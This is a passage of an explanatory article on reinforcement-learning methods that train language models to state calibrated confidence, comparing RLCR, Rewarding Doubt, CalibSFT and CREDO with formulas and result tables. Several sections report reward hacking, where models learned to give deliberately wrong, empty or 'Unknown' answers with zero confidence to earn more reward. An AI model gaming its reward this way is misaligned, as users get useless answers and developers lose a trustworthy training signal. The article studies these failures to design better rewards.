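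Token probabilities can still sharpen under RLCR, because the best policy is still to answer A every time. But the model also outputs a confidence, which is best set at 80%, so its output can amount to "probably A", as Paul Christiano wanted.

### When a wrong answer earns more

The bonus for a right answer is essential. Without it, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.16 when $p$ is 0.8. A model can get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues continued training an RLVR model on the calibration term alone, it became perfectly calibrated by giving empty or trivial answers with no confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

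Even with the bonus, some proper scoring rules reward deliberate errors. If we replace the squared gap with the log score, a model that reports its true belief expects

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=0.2$, this is $0.20-0.32-0.18=-0.30$. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, again earns 0, so the model scores higher by deliberately answering wrong. This holds whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

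Damani and colleagues first tried the log score on an artificial task. The model saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, so even its best guess was usually doubtful. It soon learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. When trained with the squared gap instead, the model kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, their log-score model did not fall into this pattern of invalid answers.

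Other models did collapse on real questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which compared a range of rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. This version leaves out two of the paragraphs normally supplied with each question, so the model sometimes had to rely on memory. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

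| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer only (RLVR) | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the squared gap doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus of 1 plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap without the bonus | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty for the squared gap between confidence and correctness makes the expected reward $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$ when the model's confidence matches its chance $p$ of being correct. This reward is negative when $p$ is below 50%. As expected, the model lost proportionately more accuracy on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Late in training with such rewards, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

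Training did not always produce this exploit. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled penalty and the log score reduced accuracy almost to zero, but on ordinary HotpotQA they lowered it by about a percentage point or less. Reducing the log term to about a fifth of its weight removed the problem, since a deliberate error then earns a higher expected reward only when the best answer has about a 1% chance or less of being right.

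Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points at a confidence threshold of $t$. Imagine marking each answer at every threshold from 0 to 1. A model that states confidence $q$ answers at every threshold below $q$ and abstains at every threshold above it. If the weight on each threshold is $2(1-t)$, a right answer and a wrong answer earn, respectively,

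$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. RLCR therefore amounts to applying the abstention test at all thresholds at once, so it can train a model to distinguish 76% confidence from 99%, which a single threshold cannot do. Changing the weights changes which mistakes are penalised most. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and the trained models' errors generally shifted in the intended direction.

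### What RLCR changed in practice

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. For comparison, they trained a second network to predict when the RLVR model was right.

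| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the familiar questions. It also improved the AUROC, so the model did more than lower all its confidences by the same amount. The improvement in discrimination was moderate, though. A model that always stated 62% confidence on HotpotQA would get a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

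An average ECE of 0.21 on the unfamiliar questions is still a large error, and calibration varied between tests. The RLVR model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything. It looked well calibrated on the common-sense questions by coincidence, because all the models were right about 90% of the time on them.

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty. The reward matters more, since giving the RLVR model the same prompt lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its average output fell from 249 tokens to 113, not much longer than the RLVR model's 92.

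RLCR also improved calibration in a model that had already been through preference training. Training the chat version of OLMo 2 7B with RLVR gave an ECE of 0.38 on HotpotQA, while training it with RLCR gave 0.09 with almost the same accuracy. RLCR's AUROC was only 0.58, however, so most of the improvement came from bringing overall confidence closer to accuracy rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

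A second experiment, on mathematics, shows how such training can make answers worse. The RLCR model's analyses of its own solutions were generic, so the researchers first trained the model on 500 better examples written by DeepSeek R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because it had trained on so many numerical answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%.

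### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to protect accuracy is to exclude the answer from training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, treat that answer as fixed, and then ask for a confidence from 0 to 10. They use PPO to train only the tokens of that number. The reward is the log score, limited so that a wrong answer at full confidence receives a large but finite penalty. The log score is safe here because the model cannot improve its reward by choosing a worse answer.

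They trained the chat model Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and then tested it, without further training, on medical exam questions and common-sense questions:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Medical exam | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Common sense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

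Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after the new training. The model had already been through preference training, so the results bear on whether post-training destroys self-knowledge. At first, its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, its stated confidence separated them better than agreement among repeated answers (an AUROC of 0.821) or a probe of the model's activations (0.817). Either the chat model still had information about which answers were likely to be right, or it learned during the new training which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong. The gains on medical questions suggest that it learned more than patterns specific to trivia, but they were much smaller. In the same comparison, models trained with PPO-M and PPO-C, the corrected preference rewards, still had an ECE above 0.3.

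It is unclear whether it is better to train confidence separately or together with answering. Damani and colleagues tried training only the analysis and the confidence, starting from their RLVR model and using the squared gap. On HotpotQA, the ECE was fairly low at 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly equal AUROCs on mathematics, 0.81 for Rewarding Doubt and 0.82 for RLCR.

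### How much accuracy does RLCR cost?

In theory RLCR costs no accuracy, since the likeliest answer always earns the most. Other teams have since repeated the comparison with RLVR, among them Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. These are their results on tasks like those used in training, beside the original ones:

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
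|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
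| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

RLCR was less accurate in every row, usually by one to three points and once by seven. In the *Pitfalls* experiments, however, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on mathematics from 64.2% to 65.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. Even the Llama model, which lost seven points on mathematics, gained almost two there.

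The formula suggests one reason for the losses. Under RLVR, raising the chance of a right answer by 10 points always adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, going from 10% to 20% adds only $0.04-0.01=0.03$, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Better answers always increase the expected reward under RLCR, but the incentive is weak on the hardest questions, where a model has the most to learn. None of these teams tested this explanation, and variation between training runs may account for the smallest gaps.

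Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by asking the model for two confidences, one in its reasoning ($c_r$) and one in its answer ($c_a$). Their reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a-c_r)^2$, which encourages agreement between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to $c_r^2$, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake. With the Llama model, accuracy on mathematics rose from RLCR's 52.1% to 56.7%, and the ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

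This reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer confidence. Algebraically, the expected reward is always highest when $c_a$ is somewhat below the true chance of being right, because raising $c_a$ also raises $c_r$, which is penalised whenever the answer is wrong. This slight push towards caution may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident. On those tasks, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

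### Why the stated numbers bunch together

A reward can only reinforce what a model actually tries. The *Pitfalls* paper reports that before any confidence training, three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even when the answers were wrong. Suppose a model could state one of several values, and it states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The push that training gives to that value is

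$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating the value and $\bar u$ is the model's current average. Take a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. If it says 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 40% in the other, the push towards 40% is about 0.003. If it already said 40% half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

After RLCR, Qwen3 8B still concentrated its confidence on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the paper's main results, the AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 in the starting model to 0.82 after RLCR. The paper's claim that RLCR lowers the ECE without improving discrimination is therefore overstated, although its plot of the training run supports the claim.

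The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The starting model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the target is 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. The researchers then balance the examples so that every target appears equally often. They train the model to state these confidences after both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning only from the right ones.

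| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination beat RLCR alone on every measure, including accuracy. CalibSFT also improved the ECE and AUROC of four other methods of confidence training.

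Fan and colleagues blame the written number. A model has to sample digits to state its confidence, and in their tests the models ended up using the same few values for right and wrong answers. The probabilities behind the digits contained more information than the sampled digits. When the researchers replaced the RLVR model's written number with an average over all the digits it might have written, its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining. The ECE hardly changed because the average was still much too high.

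Their method, CREDO, does away with the written number. They set aside two tokens in the vocabulary, H for high and L for low, and after each answer they read the model's logits for both:

$$c=\sigma(z_H-z_L)$$

If the logit for H is 2 higher than the logit for L, the confidence $c$ is 88%. Since $c$ varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can directly reduce the squared gap between $c$ and its target, without relying on the model to sample a better number. When training the model to solve problems, the method also gives more weight to answers with surprising outcomes, such as confident mistakes.

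The finer scale is useful to a program that accepts answers above a confidence threshold. On mathematics, the program would have 372 usable thresholds to choose from with CREDO and 15 with RLCR. Among the most confident half of answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. In programming, the figures were 88.5% and 80.9%. Part of this advantage comes from better answers, since the CREDO models were also more accurate overall.

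CREDO in effect restores a calibrated token probability, like the one a good base model assigns to a multiple-choice letter, but keeps it separate from the probability of the answer. It trains a new probability for the purpose, whereas temperature repair recalibrates existing ones after training.

### From numbers to words

Most people would rather read "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" than a numerical confidence score. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tried to produce such wording in two steps. First, the model writes an answer with a confidence score for each sentence, and reinforcement learning adjusts the scores. Then a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is prompted to rewrite the answer with hedges that match the scores. They kept the steps separate partly because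 reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat a few outputs, which would have meant the same hedge in every sentence.

Their main target, which they call faithful calibration, also differs from RLCR's. They reward the model when its confidence score matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy and ordinary calibration.

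The "metacognitive feedback" is a further self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its sentences have faithful scores, and the researchers compare this prediction $F_{\text{pred}}$ with the real share $F_{\text{gold}}$:

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of an answer's advantage by $1+Z$, but only if the answer's scores are more faithful than average for its group. This factor is 1.91 when the prediction is 50% and the real share is 80%, and 2 when the prediction is perfect.

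The researchers trained on only 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. They scored the match between stated confidence and consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the self-assessment, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

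Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. The rewriting preserved nearly all the match. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to improve its hedging.

A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its own samples without reflecting its accuracy. A model that repeats the same misconception in every sample is perfectly faithful if it states 100% confidence, and Huang and colleagues' DPO-trained model usually did repeat its confident mistakes. Faithfulness and accurate confidence also diverged in Liu and colleagues' results. Llama's consistency predicted its accuracy better without the self-assessment (Brier score 0.20) than with it (0.26), though the order was reversed for Qwen.

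### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need a way to tell whether an answer is right, and most of the experiments used short answers that a program or another model could check. The closest they come to open questions is a task with several acceptable answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that Qwen3 8B gives three different answers at once, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared gap between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

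On a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be plausible, 77% of the diagnoses in these lists were acceptable, compared with 65% when the researchers sampled an ordinary RLCR model three times. The lists also used fewer than half as many tokens. But the first diagnosis in the list was acceptable only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the ordinary model, so on this task the lists gave a better account of the possibilities but a worse best guess. There was no such conflict in programming, where the first program in the list passed its tests 48% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program from the ordinary model.

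For essays, advice and explanations there is usually no list of acceptable answers, so developers rely on human feedback. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences could score these answers, though they did not test this. The language model would then learn to state the probability that raters approve its answer, rather than the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose raters approve every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones, which is about the share of wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' judges approved in one reading task after PPO. A model that is right half the time would earn approval 85% of the time, so training with a proper scoring rule would lead it to state 85% confidence.

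Adding a calibration penalty to an ordinary preference reward carries another risk. RLCR works because a right answer earns a full point more than a wrong one. Suppose raters notice errors so seldom that a right answer earns only 0.3 more on average. With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$0.3p-p(1-p)=p\,(p-0.7)$$

which is negative whenever the model is less than 70% sure. A fluent answer that the model knows to be false, with zero confidence attached, would then earn more than its best attempt. Raters might of course mark down an answer that comes with zero confidence, and a developer could shrink the calibration penalty, but the penalty that is safe depends on how well the raters can detect the truth.

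There is less evidence on whether people like the results. Human raters in Liu and colleagues' study found its hedged answers more natural than those of an earlier method 98% of the time, and more helpful 95% of the time. The earlier method trained models on simple sentence templates, which the models tended to repeat, so the ratings show that hedging need not be clumsy. But the raters did not compare hedged answers with confident ones, which is the comparison that matters for training a model on raters' preferences.

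The evaluations of RLCR and Rewarding Doubt measured accuracy and confidence, but not how clear or responsive the answers were. The most direct evidence on chat quality still comes from Leng and colleagues' corrected preference training, one version of which improved both calibration and chat scores.
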